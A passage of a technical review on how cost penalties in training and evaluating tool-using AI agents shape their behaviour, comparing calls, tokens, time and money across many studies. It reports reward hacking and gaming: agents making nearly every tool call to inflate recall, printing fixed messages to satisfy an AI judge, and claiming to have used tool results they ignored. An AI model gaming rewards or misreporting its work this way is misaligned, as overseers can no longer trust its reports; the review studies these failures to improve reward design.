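Salesforce published a similar method a month before ToolOrchestra. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question itself or pass it to any of twelve language models. The reward is

success × (*K* − λ × cost),

where success is 1 or 0, *K* is a fixed bonus and λ sets the strength of the charge. As in ToolOrchestra, a failed attempt earns nothing. But xRouter doesn't rescale costs within each group, so before the algorithm computes advantages, a saving of ten cents counts a hundred times as much as a saving of a tenth of a cent.

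This makes the choice of *K* and λ important. Suppose *K* is 1 and the developer expresses cost as a fraction of 20 cents. With λ at 1, a correct answer from the 10-cent expert scores 0.5. With λ at 3, it scores −0.5, which is worse than failing, so the model would learn not to ask the expert even on questions only the expert can solve. In ToolOrchestra, a correct answer can't score below a wrong one.

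Qian and colleagues trained versions with λ at 1, 2 and 3. For comparison, they also gave untrained models access to the same pool of models. The table shows average results across eight math and coding benchmarks, weighted equally.

| Model choosing | Average score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 39.0% | 0.94¢ |
| xRouter, λ = 1 | 71.4% | 0.69¢ |
| xRouter, λ = 2 | 72.6% | 0.58¢ |
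| xRouter, λ = 3 | 71.1% | 0.65¢ |
| GPT-5-nano, untrained | 71.1% | 0.31¢ |
| GPT-5, untrained | 74.5% | 2.73¢ |

Training nearly doubled the small model's score and brought it close to GPT-5 at about a fifth of the cost. But the untrained GPT-5-nano did almost as well and was cheaper on all eight benchmarks, so a developer could have saved more by using it than by training the small model.

Tripling λ lowered the average cost by only about 5%, and the middle value of λ gave the lowest cost. Qian and colleagues suggest that a very large λ hurts accuracy and that training then changes spending unpredictably to recover it. GRPO may also contribute, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ in any group where every attempt succeeds. The differences could also be due to chance, since each setting has only one trained model.

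The router usually read the question, picked another model and passed on or rewrote its reply. It didn't learn to switch models in response to intermediate results. When Qian and colleagues added five models to the pool after training, accuracy stayed the same or improved, but spending rose because the router tended to choose stronger, more expensive models. They had varied the model list and simulated price changes during training, much as ToolOrchestra does.

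### One weight for every tool (SlimSearcher)

A developer can also add prices to a count of tool calls by giving each type of tool its own weight. In *SlimSearcher*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) include such weights in a reward for web-research agents but set them all to 1, which produces an ordinary count of calls. They acknowledge that this leaves out differences in delay and price between tools.

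Their reward multiplies correctness, which is 1 or 0, by two efficiency gates, one for tool calls and one for tokens. Each gate compares a rollout with the leanest correct rollout in its group:

gate = 2 / (1 + *e*^*x*), where *x* is the excess as a fraction of the minimum.

A correct rollout that makes twice as many calls as necessary has *x* = 1 and keeps 54% of its reward. If it also writes twice as many tokens, it keeps 29%.

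The formula breaks down when the correct rollout with the fewest calls made none. The excess is then divided by almost zero, so *x* becomes enormous, and every correct answer that used a tool gets practically zero reward, the same as a wrong answer. One lucky guess without tools would have this effect on its whole group. Such guesses may have been rare, since Xie and colleagues aimed for difficult research questions and their models kept searching.

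The table shows the results for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent with 30 billion parameters. XBench-DeepSearch is another set of web-research questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 71.3% | 79.0% | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| BrowseComp | 41.0% | 44.7% | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| GAIA | 68.2% | 70.9% | 20.6 | 10.6 |
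| HLE | 35.8% | 37.6% | 23.9 | 19.8 |

These figures include the effect of supervised training on the leanest successful rollouts. For a second model, Qwen3-30B, Xie and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the comparison to the leanest rollout. Relative to that run, the full reward cut calls by 21% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on GAIA and fell by about a point or less on the other three benchmarks. So even a reward that counted every call equally removed many calls with little loss of accuracy.

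Without the correctness gate, the same model almost stopped using its tools. It averaged 0.07 calls per question on GAIA and answered 13.6% correctly, compared with 20.1 calls and 69.9% under the full reward.

More realistic weights would still leave a problem, because the cost of a call depends on how a tool is used as well as on its type. Qin and colleagues found that using the more expensive Claude Opus to direct the same solver model lowered the total cost on their version of HLE from $1.59 to $1.50 per question and raised accuracy by three points. ToolOrchestra's reward would reflect this saving because it uses the total cost of the run, but a fixed weight for each model would not.

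### A charge for tool delay without training

Prices can also change an agent system's behaviour when no model is learning. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compete for each task. Each model submits a short plan. A formula scores the plans on estimated value and cost, and the winner carries out the task. The formula estimates cost by multiplying the model's price per token by the length of its plan.

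The main experiments didn't charge for tool calls. In an extra simulation on 100 tasks, Alazraki and colleagues added

β × tool calls in the plan × average delay per call.

| Strength of the charge (β) | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 33% | 18% | 23% |
| 1 | 29% | 34% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 32% | 29% | 28% | 11% |

The largest model's share of the tasks fell from 23% to 11%. Its plans contained the most tool calls, averaging 2.48 compared with 0.64 for the smallest model, so it lost the most from the charge.

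This simulation tests how a scoring formula allocates tasks. It doesn't test reinforcement learning, since no model learned to plan or act differently because of the charge. Alazraki and colleagues don't report accuracy for these allocations, so some tasks may have gone to models that couldn't do them. The simulation also assumed the same delay for every call, so the charge was in practice a count of planned calls.

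### What comes with a price

Providers set prices for commercial reasons as well as to cover their costs. Alazraki and colleagues note that the price of running the same Qwen3 model varies with the provider, region, traffic and competition. A discount saves the buyer money, but it doesn't mean the tool uses less computation. Price is therefore the wrong training signal for a developer who wants to reduce energy use or free up processors.

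An agent trained while an expert model is discounted learns to consult it more often, and may continue to do so after the discount ends. Varying prices during training can teach an agent to respond to them, but once in use it can do so only if the prompt or the tool descriptions contain the current prices. Even then, Qian and colleagues expect that some of the choices their model learned will no longer be the best as new models appear and prices change.

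The price of a tool call also excludes harm to anyone who isn't paying for it. If an agent sends a client's confidential file to a cheap outside service, the client bears the risk, but the call costs the same. A developer would have to penalize such calls separately or forbid them.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how an objective can harm the people it leaves out. They set up two markets, each with ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram. Language-model agents wrote the tools' descriptions with the sole objective of getting the tools selected more often, and other agents chose tools based only on those descriptions. With all five seller models tested, the descriptions claimed that the tools could return more and more kinds of data, including some that they usually failed to return.

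With four of the seller models, buyers still mostly found tools that worked. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions became so alike that buyers often picked whichever tool came first in the list. The share of Amazon questions they could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random. Tang and colleagues told buyers that every tool cost the same, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when sellers also compete on price. A buyer trained to save money might be easier to mislead, because an inflated description would make a cheap tool look like a good deal.

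ToolOrchestra partly protects against this. Su and colleagues ran each language model it offers as a tool on ten sample tasks, then had another model write the description from the results. A developer could do the same for any new tool before letting an agent compare its price with those of other tools.

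## Saving tokens on each call and spending more on the task (GitHub Copilot)

A developer who isn't training a model can still choose the wrong cost to reduce, just as the designer of a reward can. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, which two of its engineers published on 2 September 2026, describes changes to the software around the models in GitHub Copilot, which involved no training. One change GitHub tested shortened the results of individual tool calls but made the average task more expensive.

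### Shorter results, longer tasks

GitHub tested RTK (Rust Token Killer), an open-source utility that shortens the output of shell commands before an agent reads it. On benchmark coding tasks, the shortened results sometimes lacked a detail the model needed. The model then reopened the original output or ran the command again, and each extra step lengthened the prompt for the rest of the task. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, while the completion rate held steady. GitHub doesn't say how large the increases were.

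The earlier example of a run with ten calls and a 5,000-token starting prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose the tool's result accounts for 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens each call adds. A compressor cuts each result to 1,000 tokens, but the agent needs two extra calls to recover missing details. The last row includes the discount for cached input.

| | Full results, 10 calls | Short results, 10 calls | Short results, 12 calls |
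|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per result | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool-result tokens in total | 15,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Input tokens over the whole task | 165,000 | 137,500 | 182,000 |
| Cost of input, in fresh tokens | 39,000 | 31,750 | 38,900 |

With the two extra calls, the agent receives 20% less tool output but processes 10% more input, and it also has to write those calls. A reward for short tool results would still score this run higher than the one with full results, even though a reward based on all input tokens would rank it last.

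JetBrains' *Does “rtk” skill really cut agent tokens by 60–90%?* (2026) partly supports GitHub's finding. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 86 tasks with and without RTK. At low reasoning effort, the median task cost 7.6% more with RTK and took 13.8% more turns. At high effort, the cost didn't change. The quality of the work was the same with and without RTK.

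However, JetBrains saw few of the recovery steps that GitHub describes. The agent opened a saved original only once in the full runs. JetBrains also examined six pairs of runs with very different numbers of turns and found that the model had mostly just solved the task a different way. Missing details may therefore explain only part of the extra cost, at least in Claude Code.

RTK also had little text to compress, because Claude Code reads files with its own tools, which RTK doesn't affect. The command output that RTK can shorten made up just under 20% of the text in tool results. JetBrains estimated that even strong compression of this output would save only about 3% of input tokens.

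RTK's built-in counter showed 96.2 million tokens saved during the low-effort run, even though the bill rose. The counter compares the shortened text with everything the command printed. Printing one large data file added 320,000 tokens to the reported savings, although Claude Code would have cut the output off after a few thousand. An agent trained to maximize this counter could raise its score by printing huge files it didn't need.

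### What GitHub removed instead

GitHub then built its own compressor. Early versions also removed too much, which raised the cost of tasks and lowered the success rate. For example, they shortened the output of `git diff`, which lists changes to code, and agents kept reopening the original.

The final version leaves source code, diffs and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged. It groups search results more compactly but keeps every match. It shortens only repetitive output, such as progress messages from installing or testing software, and only when this saves a substantial amount.

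The agent can always open the full original, which limits the harm from a bad cut and helps GitHub detect one. If agents often open originals, rerun commands or repeat searches, the compressor has probably removed something useful. In offline tests, agents almost never opened the originals, and GitHub detected no significant drop in success. In a controlled experiment with users, the compressor lowered usage costs by 5.5%.

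Recovery actions are an incomplete signal, because an agent that doesn't realize a detail is missing won't look for it. They would also become less informative if a training reward penalized them. The agent could then learn to guess the missing detail instead of looking for it, and the compressor would seem to work better than it did.

In a simpler change, GitHub removed the number that Copilot's file reader put before every line. Older editing tools needed the numbers to locate a change, but the current tools match the surrounding code instead. This cut the cost of running the model by about 5% offline and about 3% per user online. Edits failed no more often than before, and GitHub detected no material harm to quality or user satisfaction.

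Training the agent on a token-based reward would not have produced this saving, because the software added the numbers and the agent could not remove them. The agent could only have used fewer tokens on them by reading fewer lines, including some that it needed.

GitHub also saved 2.3% by removing unnecessary turns. When a background job finished, the software used to notify the agent without including the result, so the agent had to fetch it. Processing two jobs could take four model calls. The software now delivers both results together, so the agent needs only one call.

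Shortening the instructions for launching sub-agents was riskier. Copilot's rewrite was about half as long, but it turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule, and some independent agents then ran one after another. GitHub's offline tests missed the problem, which appeared only in an experiment with users. A reward for shorter prompts would have favoured the faulty version, since a token count doesn't measure the lost time. The corrected instructions saved about 1,300 tokens per turn and lowered cost per active hour by 2.9%.

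GitHub limits its conclusion about RTK to the set-up and tasks it tested, not output compression in general. Tighter instructions for file tools had worked well in Copilot's code reviewer, but similar ones raised costs in the command-line agent, so GitHub left them out of the agent. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so its smaller percentages are hard to judge.

### A vendor's measurements (PointFive)

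*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports the experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%. Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive, which sells software for managing AI and cloud spending. PointFive (2026) acknowledges that the study isn't independent research, and its conclusion that companies need a clearer view of their spending supports the case for buying its product. But the compressor that raised the bill was PointFive's own experimental build, and the company has released data on individual runs.

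The main analysis covers 2,848 runs of Claude Code on 103 tasks. The experimental build, RTK-ML, ranks search results by relevance and shortens them. The 6.8% increase has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 11.3%. Unmodified RTK removed only 1.3% of tool-output tokens and lowered the bill by 2.7%, but the confidence interval included zero on the tasks held back for confirmation. Between 96% and 98% of runs succeeded in every configuration, so the tasks were too easy to reveal small losses in quality.

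About 80% of the bill went to storing and rereading cached text. An average run reread about 117,000 cached tokens, while tool output averaged about 2,100 tokens with the smallest model and around 500 with the other two. Compressing that output could save very little, and an extra turn could easily cost more than the compression saved. With RTK-ML, the agent averaged 4.69 turns instead of 4.46, made its first edit later and repeated more searches.

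The compression was less even than the figure of 38.4% suggests. In the analysis of 100 tasks with the smallest model, RTK-ML removed less than 0.1% of the output on 87 tasks. Lost text can hardly explain a higher bill on those tasks. The new order of the search results, or chance, may have contributed.

A smaller experiment shows how a token-based score can favour worse work. Weinberger and Hozez gave a model one attempt to fix each of 40 programs, with either full or compressed context. Compression cut tokens by 73%. But each edit had to quote the existing code exactly, and compression had altered some of that code, so the number of edits that could be applied fell from 27 to 15. The model solved two tasks with the full context and one with the compressed context, so compression nearly doubled the number of tasks solved per token even though the model solved fewer tasks. These counts are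 far too small to measure a success rate.

The results also depended on the agent. Headroom, another compression tool, raised the bill by 48.4% in Claude Code. In Codex, with a different model, it lowered the estimated cost by 12.5% but more than tripled the running time. A reward based on money alone would have been higher with Headroom in Codex, despite the longer running time, and lower with it in Claude Code.

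The academic paper *Beyond Token Savings* supports the general point with nearly 35,000 runs that used different ways of shortening an agent's history. On software repairs with a Qwen model, one method cleared old tool results only when the prompt passed a set length, and another cleared them after every step. They used similar numbers of tokens and solved 53.7% and 51.3% of the tasks, respectively. But the first cut the estimated input bill by 29% and the second by only 5%, because rewriting the prompt so often loses the discount for cached text. On a set of command-line tasks, some methods used about a third of the tokens but took 20–80% longer.

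### Fewer tokens and more processor time

Even counting all the tokens used in each task can lead to the wrong choice. In *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that receive many similar requests. An agent can call a language model for each request, or use the model once to write a small program that handles the rest. They compared rules for deciding when such a tool is worth building. Like GitHub, they didn't train the model to make this choice.

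One rule was to build a tool when the expected token savings justified it. Under steady demand, this cut token use to 0.26 times the level without tools, but the graphics processors (GPUs) running the model were busy for 1.86 times as long.

Both results can be true because GPU time per token varies. Wei and colleagues measured this for two kinds of task, called Bits and Pyramid.

| | Bits | Pyramid |
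|---|---|---|
| GPU time to answer one request | 76.9 ms | 53.8 ms |
| GPU time to build the tool | 378.3 ms | 4,294.2 ms |
| Uses needed to repay the tokens | 2 | 3 |
| Uses needed to repay the GPU time | 5 | 80 |

Suppose that 40 Pyramid requests arrive. Answering them one by one takes about 2.2 seconds of GPU time, while building the tool takes 4.3 seconds. The tool costs at most as many tokens as three answers, so building it saves more than 90% of the tokens and doubles the GPU time. (This assumes that the finished tool needs no GPU.)

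This is likely because a model can process prompt tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time. A short answer mostly involves processing the prompt, while building a tool involves generating a whole program.

An agent trained to save tokens would learn to build a Pyramid tool for any task it expected to see three times. If GPUs were the scarce resource, that would be a mistake for any task it saw fewer than 80 times. But a rule based only on GPU time saved 71% of the GPU activity and produced 32 fewer correct answers on time. In a related test under steady demand, agents that built tools answered 164 or 171 of 192 requests correctly and on time, depending on the rule, compared with 53 for agents that built none. The extra GPU time therefore improved service as well as reducing token use.

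### Training a compressor on the whole task

Some researchers have trained compressors with rewards designed to account for later costs. *AgentOCR* (2026) describes an agent that stores its history as images and chooses how strongly to compress them. Only successful attempts earned the compression reward, but applying it in every round of training could still make the agent compress too aggressively, so the researchers applied it only at intervals.

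Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, charge for the whole session. They trained a small network to decide how much of each tool result to keep for an agent that answers business questions. Its reward is

success − 0.3 × (session tokens / tokens without compression) − 0.2 × (excess calls / normal calls).

The final part penalizes calls the agent makes after each compression beyond the number it normally makes at that point. This addresses the problem GitHub found, because the reward falls when the agent has to fetch text again. The penalty trains only the compressor, so it doesn't teach the agent to stop looking for missing details.

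On 40 test questions, cutting every tool result to half its length raised total tokens by 3%, because the agent made more calls. Under a reward for short results, the same rule would have counted as a 50% saving. When TRACER set how much to cut, total tokens fell by 31%, and the agent answered 77% of the questions correctly instead of 73%.

*CoACT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks each shortened tool result without waiting for the task to end. A model proposes several shorter versions of every tool result. The researchers discard any that change the agent's next action, then train a compressor on the shortest of the rest. If every version changes the next action, they keep the full text. On software repairs with a Qwen model, this reduced tokens per task from 3.8 million to 2.4 million, and the success rate rose from 57.0% to 60.5%.

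But the check covers only the next action. If a test log contains an error message that the agent won't need until ten steps later, a version of the log without that message can still pass.

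## Calls, tokens, time and money compared on the same runs

In GitHub's test, shorter tool results saved tokens on each call but raised the cost of the whole task. Measures of the whole task can also conflict. The table shows an invented example in which four runs of the same coding task all produce correct code.

| Run | How the agent works | Tool calls | Tokens | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
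| A | Small calls, one after another | 12 | 30,000 | 40 s | $0.06 |
| B | One large script | 1 | 90,000 | 300 s | $0.18 |
| C | Several agents in parallel | 15 | 150,000 | 20 s | $0.30 |
| D | Asks an expert model | 2 | 10,000 | 60 s | $0.50 |

The token count for D covers only the agent's own tokens, not the expert's.

B makes the fewest calls, D uses the fewest tokens, C finishes first and A costs the least. But B is the slowest, C makes the most calls and uses the most tokens, and D costs the most.

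All four runs earn the same outcome reward, so with GRPO and an additive penalty, only the penalty affects what the model learns. The next table gives the advantages for a penalty proportional to each measure. As in the earlier examples, the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

| Run | Penalty on calls | On tokens | On time | On money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.74 | +0.73 | +0.57 | +1.23 |
| B | +1.07 | −0.37 | −1.72 | +0.49 |
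| C | −1.23 | −1.46 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| D | +0.90 | +1.10 | +0.40 | −1.48 |

Run A uses a third as many tokens as B, costs a third as much and takes less than a seventh of the time, yet a penalty per call trains the model to work like B. A penalty on time gives A, C and D similar advantages because B is so slow, even though C takes a third as long as D.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a software-repair agent that proposes several actions at each step and has a second model score them. With five proposals per step, the average run fell from 46.4 steps to 35.9, and the share of tasks solved rose slightly, from 75.5% to 76.0%. But the total cost was 2.32 times as high, because generating and scoring the proposals cost more than the shorter runs saved. This set-up would therefore do better than the original agent under a charge per step, but worse under a charge in dollars.

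### Calls: more work in each request

A penalty per call encourages an agent to make fewer calls, which it can do by putting more into each one. This can be a real saving, as when a model trained with OTC-PO looked up Verdi and Thomas in one search, while the baseline used three.

In Run B, the agent writes a single script for the whole job and sees no results until the script ends. If the script has ten commands and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the whole script works only about 60% of the time. An agent that makes separate calls can correct the first mistake before it affects the rest.

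*CUA-Gym* (2026) reports a milder form of this packing in agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Training limited the number of steps per task but not the calls within each step. The agents went from about one call per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and their runs became 33–45% shorter with about the same success. They combined predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format, but kept actions separate when they needed to see the result of one before taking the next.

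This looks like a sensible response to the limit rather than reward hacking, but it shows that agents can learn to use whatever a limit doesn't count. Run B's giant script is only a prediction of what a penalty per call could encourage.

### Tokens: work that the counter misses

Penalizing tokens encourages short prompts, brief writing and little rereading. It also encourages an agent to hand work to anything the counter doesn't cover. Run D scores best because the developer counts only the agent's own tokens. If the expert read and wrote 60,000 tokens, D's total would be 70,000, and A would score best with 30,000. Parallel agents create the same problem. If the main agent in run C used only 8,000 of the 150,000 tokens and the developer counted only those, C would score better than D.

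A penalty per call can have similar gaps. If a developer penalizes web searches but not running code, an agent can write a program that downloads a dozen web pages in one unpenalized call. These examples follow from the counting rules and don't come from training runs.

Counting every model and tool that a run uses is only a partial remedy, because a plain token total treats a small model's token like an expert model's, which may cost many times as much.

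### Time: more agents at once

A reward for speed, like MiniMax's, encourages an agent to work in parallel. Run C finishes 20 seconds sooner than run A but uses five times as many tokens and costs five times as much. An agent could even start several sub-agents on the same subtask and use whichever finishes first.

The evidence that agents learn to do this is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists useless sub-agents among the failures researchers have reported, but attributes them to a bonus for parallel work, like Moonshot's, rather than to a reward for finishing early.

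*ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason in parallel branches, partly through a reward for speed. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the model added redundant branches. They credit the model's supervised training on well-divided problems and the small, capped speed reward. A larger speed reward might have a different effect.

Extra branches are sometimes useful. *Parason* distinguishes between dividing a task into parts, which shortens the longest path, and trying several solutions at once, which uses more tokens to improve accuracy. If the attempts run in parallel, the elapsed time can be the same whether the second one is useful or a duplicate.

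More agents don't always save time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a coding run in which the main agent started many sub-agents and waited for their reports before writing any code. The run ended while the main agent was still planning, and passed none of 785 tests. An outcome reward discourages failures like this, but it doesn't discourage using extra agents that leave the result unchanged.

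### Money: prices that don't follow use

A charge in dollars rewards an agent for using cheap tools, including those with a temporary discount. Suppose $0.48 of run D's bill is the expert's fee, and the provider waives it for a month. D then costs $0.02 and becomes the cheapest run, although the expert does as much computation as before. A flat subscription has the same effect, because another call adds nothing to the bill.

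Very low prices also allow waste. At a hundredth of a cent per search, an agent can make 100 pointless searches for one cent. Unless the developer also penalizes time, the delay doesn't lower the agent's reward. Both examples describe the incentive, and an agent might not learn to act on it.

### What counts as a call, and how many are free

A developer who penalizes tool calls has to decide what counts as one call and when the penalty begins. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) makes both choices explicit. Its method, PROVE, which IBM published in June 2026, trains models on tasks with a known reference solution. The model works with 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a travel agency.

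PROVE gives credit for each reference call the model makes in the right order. This credit alone would encourage extra calls, since every additional call is another chance to match the reference. The efficiency term therefore subtracts

α × max(0, calls − *B*) / *B*, where *B* = *n* + ⌈β × *n*⌉.

Here *n* is the number of calls in the reference solution, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Abdelaziz and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the model can make two extra calls without penalty. Nine calls give a penalty of 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.25, which the method multiplies by a weight of 0.15 and subtracts from the total reward.

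The budget counts calls rather than steps. A reference solution might make three parallel calls in one step. If *n* counted steps, the budget would be two, and a model that made the same three calls would receive a penalty of 0.25. Because *n* counts calls, *n* = 3, the budget is five, and the model receives no penalty.

The slack in the budget also removes one cause of tool avoidance. If the budget is at least three calls, a failed run with three calls gets the same efficiency term as a failed run with none, and the three calls can earn credit for matching the reference. But PROVE penalizes calls over the budget whether or not the run succeeds.

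If the reference solution to the invented coding task used eight calls, the budget would be 12. Runs A, B and D would receive no penalty, so the model would no longer learn to prefer B's single script to A's small calls. Run C would be three calls over budget, and its weighted penalty would be only about 0.02. But if the four runs were otherwise equal, GRPO would turn that penalty into an advantage of −1.73.

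Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the slack by training Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward. In the table, BFCL Multi-Turn tests conversations that need several function calls, and T-Eval tests skills such as planning and choosing a tool separately.

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
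| Budget without slack (β = 0) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Budget with slack (β = 0.5) | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

On two of the three benchmarks, penalizing the model from the first extra call was worse than not penalizing extra calls. Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that some extra calls gather information the model needs.

Another of their experiments weakens this evidence. When they kept the slack but generated the training data with a different model, the BFCL score fell to 22.6, almost the same drop as from removing the slack. The τ²-Bench score barely changed with the new data (29.0), so the three-point loss from removing the slack is somewhat more convincing on that benchmark. The comparison also gives no call counts, so it doesn't show how many more calls the model made with the slack.

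A free token allowance can also create loopholes. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools safely, does not penalize the first 400 tokens of a turn, then subtracts (tokens − 400) / 400 from the reward. An agent that writes 800 tokens in one turn loses 1 point, but it loses nothing if it splits the same text evenly over two turns. The penalty also has no upper limit, and a turn of 1,600 tokens loses 3 points, as much as an agent can earn for behaving safely.

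### Rewards for calls that leave out their cost

Agents can also exploit a reward related to tool calls when it doesn't penalize cost. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools such as molecular-weight calculators and compound databases. The questions need 3.15 calls on average.

One reward measured only recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made. The model learned to call almost everything, averaging 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Recall reached 98.3%, but precision, the share of the model's calls that were needed, fell to 19.7%. In 97% of the runs, the model used all its allowed calls without giving an answer.

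The researchers then rewarded F1, which combines precision and recall. If a question needs three calls and the model makes all three among *m* calls, F1 is 6/(3 + *m*), which is 1 for three calls, 0.67 for six and 0.29 for eighteen. A model that makes only two of the three needed calls, and no others, gets 0.80. Unlike a penalty per call, this reward also falls when the model leaves out a needed call.

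With precision in the reward, the model averaged close to three calls and always finished. Its F1 score for choosing tools was 32.8 with the recall reward and 95.4 with the best version of the precision reward. Dariani and colleagues attribute the whole gap to the precision term, but that version also differed from the recall reward in other ways. A version that changed only the precision term scored 92.1. The model had scored 85.6 before training, so the recall reward made it far worse at choosing tools.

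A model can get better at calling tools while its answers get worse. Adding reinforcement learning on the F1 reward after supervised training raised Llama 3.1 8B's tool score from 94.8 to 95.9, but lowered its share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%, a drop of 11 questions out of 200. The reward depended only on the calls, so reporting the results well did not increase it.

Rewards for following a procedure can have a similar effect. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained a software-repair agent with extra rewards for completing stages of the work, and a language model judged some of those stages. When nothing discouraged empty actions, the agent learned to satisfy the judge by printing fixed messages and repeating commands.

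Their remedy was a small set of rules that a program can check, such as penalties for running the same command a third time in a row or running a command that only waits. Without these rules, the agent made 18.7% more calls and solved 49.4% of the test problems instead of 56.0%. As in Li and Shi's experiments with destructive commands, the penalty applied only to actions that a rule could identify as bad. But one rule penalizes repeating a command when nothing has changed in the agent's environment, which an agent sometimes needs to do, for instance to check whether an outside service is working again.

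### Calls with no effect on the answer

An agent can also make reasonable-looking calls but ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They studied research agents that were rewarded in training for correct formatting and correct answers, whether or not the agent used what it found.

They retrained one such agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. It then made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. Search may have been the most helpful tool, so this imbalance alone doesn't prove that the search calls were useless.

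In a second, more revealing test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's result with the word "content". In the example they publish, the agent wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to the next thing to check. They say this happened consistently across questions but don't report how often it happened or how often it changed the final answer.

Their own method requires the agent to state after each result whether it was helpful and to cite the passages it relied on. During training, the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the change in the agent's confidence that the result was helpful. The agent receives a reward of 0.7 for that test if its confidence drops from 90% to 20%, and nothing if it stays at 90%.

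The agent trained this way answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Part of the agent's advantage may come from supervised training on examples from GPT-5, although that training alone gave much lower scores.

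A penalty per call would discourage calls like these, because an agent that ignores the results loses nothing by skipping the calls. It would not teach the agent to read the results of the calls it still makes. CARE-PO's evidence checklist has the same limitation.

### Checks that the outcome doesn't show

Some useful calls don't change the score either. An agent might confirm that a booking went through, or ask the user before deleting a file. If the booking did go through, or the user would have agreed, the score is the same without the check, so the check looks like waste.

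The ride-hailing benchmark *RideWay* has real examples. Its score for a run is

success × 0.884^(extra calls) × 0.783^(extra turns),

where a turn is a message to the user and "extra" means above the median for people who did the same task. The researchers derived the two numbers from 320 judgments, in which annotators saw two successful runs of the same task and chose the more efficient one. Three extra calls lower the score to 0.69, while three extra turns lower it to 0.48. On a logarithmic scale, an extra turn costs about twice as much as an extra call, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 3.0 times.

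Annotators minded extra calls less than extra messages, but they still minded them on average. How much they minded varied widely from call to call. In 11 test pairs that differed only in calls, the annotator preferred the run with more calls, even though the other run scored higher. In all 11, the extra calls mainly did useful work, such as verifying a plan or comparing options.

In one of these pairs, the user had asked for a male driver and a non-smoking car, then changed the time of the trip. One agent made ten calls and reapplied these preferences to both bookings. The other made five calls and dropped them, but the panel of language models that judged success passed both runs. An outcome reward based on that panel would score the runs equally, so adding a penalty per call would favour the run that dropped the preferences.

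In another pair, the annotator preferred a sightseeing plan that took 28 calls to one that took 20. The agent used 18 of the 28 calls to check travel times between stops before it chose a route.

People can often recognize these differences by reading the runs. A second annotator judged 23 pairs that differed only in calls and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them. The score agreed with one annotator on 52.2% of the pairs and with the other on 60.9%. These are small samples from Chinese-language ride-hailing, and most pairs outside this check had a single annotator, so the exact penalties may not suit other tasks. *RideWay* uses the penalties to evaluate agents, not to train them.

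### Whether efficiency rewards reduce checking

A reward that penalizes tool calls can teach an agent to skip useful checks. Suppose an agent can book a ticket with one call and confirm the booking with a second. Under the GRPO version of OTC-PO, with a recorded minimum of one call, a successful run gets a reward of 1.00 without the confirmation and 0.87 with it. If confirming lets the agent fix every failed booking, it raises the average reward only when more than 13% of bookings fail. At a failure rate of 2%, the average is 0.98 without confirming and 0.87 with it, so the model learns to skip the confirmation. If bookings never fail in the training simulation, confirming can only lower the reward.

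A traveller might pay much more to avoid a 2% chance of having no ticket, but having no ticket is scored like any other wrong answer in the reward.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether an efficiency reward makes agents check their own work less. CARE-PO comes close, because training removed some necessary calls, but the results don't show how many of those were checks. Ye and colleagues class repeated confirmation as uninformative, which is reasonable, but a reward based on the number of calls also penalizes the first confirmation.

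The closest experiment is in *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trained a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables. Adding OTC-PO's efficiency term cut tool calls per claim from 1.05 to 0.74 and raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of claims. Checking the claim is the task in this experiment, so missing an error makes the answer wrong and lowers the outcome reward. But if an agent misses an error when checking its own booking, the outcome reward may not change.

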